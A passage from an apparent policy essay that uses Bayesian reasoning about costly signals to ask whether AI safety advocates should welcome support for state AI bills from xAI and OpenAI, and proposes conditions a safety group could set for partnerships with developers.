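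Finally, suppose a similar bill comes up a year after the post. Of the developers who posted, 30 percent of the sincere and 80 percent of the insincere say nothing about it. That makes 90 sincere and 120 insincere developers who posted but said nothing about the new bill, so the chance that such a developer is sincere falls to 43 percent, lower than before the post.

| What the developer does | Sincere developers | Insincere developers | Chance that it is sincere |
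|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Posts support | 300 | 150 | 67% |
| Takes a costlier step | 300 | 30 | 91% |
| Posts support, then stays silent on a similar bill | 90 | 120 | 43% |

These figures come from Bayes' theorem. The calculation starts with the odds of sincerity, here 1 to 1, and multiplies them by the probability that a sincere developer would do what this one did, divided by the probability that an insincere one would. For the post, that ratio is 60/30, which raises the odds to 2 to 1. For the silence, it is 30/80, which then lowers them to 3 to 4, or a 43 percent chance of sincerity.

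How much a developer's silence should lower the estimate depends heavily on how many sincere developers would have spoken up. If 60 percent of them would also have stayed quiet, the chance that the developer is sincere falls only from 67 to 60 percent. A sincere supporter of SB 1047 could easily have backed SB 53, which is a reason to doubt xAI. But OpenAI and Meta took no formal position on SB 53 either, which suggests that silence was normal. A reasonable person could put the chance that xAI would accept binding rules somewhat above or below 50 percent.

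#### What makes a signal costly

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. "Tying hands" means making a public commitment that will be embarrassing to break. Sunk costs come at the start, as when a developer builds a large testing facility. Installment costs are spread over time, as with continuing checks on an AI system. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the developer may recover them later, as with an investment in models that are easier to understand.

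Musk's post was at most a case of tying hands. He called supporting the bill a "bitter pill", according to Business Insider, and pointed out that most of the xAI team worked in Palo Alto, "so this affects us too". But the bill would have cost the company money only if it became law, and going back on the post would have hurt Musk only if people held him to it. Sunk and installment costs are better evidence because a developer incurs them whether or not anyone is watching.

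A general call for restraint is even weaker evidence of sincerity, particularly when many in the field are making one. Three days before Musk backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and other institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act, so those making the call ran little risk of getting strict rules soon. If a developer has a 50 percent chance of being sincere, and 60 percent of sincere developers and 55 percent of insincere ones would join such a call, joining it raises that chance only to 52 percent.

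Even good evidence of a developer's intentions goes out of date, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem. In formal models of signalling, the sender's intentions usually stay the same, but real intentions change, especially when the sender gains power or different people take charge. Musk may have been sincere when he supported SB 1047 in August 2024. But by late 2026 xAI had lost many of its co-founders, become part of a listed company and nearly caught up with the leading developers. Advocates would therefore need newer evidence about what it would accept.

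#### Why sincerity matters more for a partnership

Suppose an endorsement is worth 1 point to a campaign, and the awkward questions it raises subtract 0.1. The campaign gains 0.9 points whether or not the developer is sincere, because a law would bind the developer either way. Someone who puts the chance of sincerity at 43 percent should therefore accept the endorsement as readily as someone who puts it at 91 percent.

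A safety group considering a partnership needs to estimate the chance that the developer is sincere, which it can do without if it is only accepting an endorsement. Suppose the group gains 1 point from a sincere partner, who acts on its advice, and loses 2 from an insincere one, who uses its name as cover for careless releases. The group then breaks even if the chance of sincerity is two-thirds, which is the estimate based on the post alone. It can expect to gain about 0.7 points after the costlier step and to lose about 0.7 after the silence. These numbers are also invented, and a group that expected less harm from a bad partner could accept a lower chance of sincerity.

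### Musk and OpenAI compared

Advocates would have gained little from Musk by welcoming his support and staying silent about xAI. He endorsed SB 1047 without any known promise from them, so they did not owe him their silence when xAI missed its deadline or exceeded its own limit. Nothing he has said suggests that he would have supported SB 53 if safety groups had been kinder to xAI in the meantime, though it is conceivable.

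In hindsight, advocates would have lost little by refusing Musk's support, since his post endorsing the bill changed no known votes. But refusing it in August 2024 would have been reckless, because a public rejection would have helped the bill's opponents.

Welcoming Musk's support while criticising xAI fits his record best. Advocates as a whole came close to doing this, though more by accident than by design. Wiener welcomed the endorsement and other people criticised xAI, but few did both.

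Conditional partnership would have made no sense for the endorsement, because the Assembly's vote was two days away and there was nothing to negotiate. It would have suited longer ties, such as Hendrycks's role as an adviser. If that role had required xAI to publish its final framework on time and respect its own limits, xAI would have broken the first condition in May 2025 and the second that August. Hendrycks could then have suspended the arrangement and explained why.

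OpenAI went in the opposite direction. Altman called for regulation in 2023, and Saunders and Kokotajlo quote him as saying that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation". OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter, though it wrote that it supported the bill's goal. A year later, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom against a patchwork of state rules and asked him to imagine how hard it would have been to win the Space Race if such rules had hampered California's aerospace industry.

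The later attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, so OpenAI had no duty under that law to disclose it. In August 2026 the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. On 9 September it endorsed four more state bills, including one to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks and one to set standards for AI auditors. The support came late, because all four had already passed the legislature. But Newsom had not yet signed them, and he had vetoed SB 1047 at the same stage.

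Advocates should welcome a developer's support while still criticizing the developer where warranted. Silently welcoming Altman's testimony in 2023 would have helped OpenAI keep a reputation as a friend of regulation, which it still had when it began fighting SB 1047. But if advocates had refused OpenAI's support in 2026 because of that fight, they would have turned away a company asking for a specific change that some of them wanted.

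Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian that "you can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails," according to The Next Web. He noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws.

By September 2026 OpenAI had a better claim to a conditional partnership than xAI, because it had publicly supported several specific laws. But these endorsements are not strong evidence either. Transformer took OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for Illinois's SB 315 as a sign that the largest developers did not expect the bill to be a heavy burden. Transformer also names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as a donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that backs "tech friendly" candidates and includes Build American AI.

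OpenAI has taken at least one step that looks like a bigger sacrifice. After the attack, it stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and in late August its largest planned run of that training was still on hold. The Next Web summarises a cynical explanation from the journalist Pranav Dixit, which is that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. OpenAI had also just lost control of its models, which gave it legal and practical reasons to stop, so some insincere developers would have done the same. The pause is better evidence of sincerity than a post, but weaker evidence than it would have been without the attack.

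A group that classed developers as friends or enemies in August 2024 would have been wrong about both xAI and OpenAI two years later. Musk had not backed another bill since SB 1047, which was a strict one. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but went on to support several other bills. Dixit also spoke to a Google DeepMind employee who wanted the government to intervene because only the leading companies were in a position to slow down. "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" the employee asked. The employee worked for a competitor, but anyone who shares this doubt has more reason to want xAI bound by law, and so to accept Musk's help in passing one.

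### Conditions a group could set

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) observes that demands on AI developers are often requests for a particular kind of signal. A safety group considering a partnership should ask for signals that outsiders can check and that an insincere developer would find hard to send. Three such signals would cover most of what went wrong with xAI.

The developer should publish its test results on the day it releases a model, including dangerous-capability evaluations, the test dates and the model version tested. If it changes a test, it should report scores on both the old and new versions for at least one release. xAI would have failed this condition with Grok 4, whose model card came six weeks late, and again when it changed its dishonesty test in 2026.

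The developer should also support the next suitable bill. To count, the support should come from the company in writing, name the bill, and arrive before the deciding vote. Musk's post met the last two requirements but not the first. A group should not demand unconditional support, since a developer can have good reasons to dislike a bill. The developer could meet the condition by identifying the provisions it objects to and proposing changes, as Anthropic did with SB 1047. Saunders and Kokotajlo contrasted this with OpenAI's conduct, though they disagreed with some of Anthropic's requests.

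Finally, the developer should comply with its own safety framework. SB 53 already requires this of large developers, so the condition adds to the law only if the framework contains limits that a model could fail to meet. xAI's framework has had no numerical limits since June 2026, so an advocacy group would have to ask for those first.

The wording of a partnership agreement needs care. When The Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI responded that its own framework was ambiguous. Calvin replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Fortune, 2026), and there was no third party to settle the dispute. A partnership agreement could name one, such as an outside auditor with access to the unpublished results.

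An auditor would also help uncover violations. After lawmakers removed outside audits from the bill, Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* warned that catching a company would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers. It added that published policies could still help a judge or jury decide what counts as normal practice in the industry. A developer that agreed to audits in every state, not just where the law requires them, would be taking on the kind of installment cost CSET describes.

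An advocacy group should apply the same conditions to every developer and publish them before it knows who will fail. Guidelight AI Standards, which helped write the letter to SpaceX's investors, wants to create uniform benchmarks that developers can reasonably follow, according to WIRED. If several groups adopted the same list of conditions, it would be harder for xAI to claim that they had singled it out or for OpenAI to claim that they were working for Musk.

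A group also has to decide what it would withdraw after a failure, such as an adviser, a joint research project or the use of its name, and how long the developer has to fix the problem. Public support for a bill should not be on that list, because a developer that fails every condition can still ask the governor to sign.
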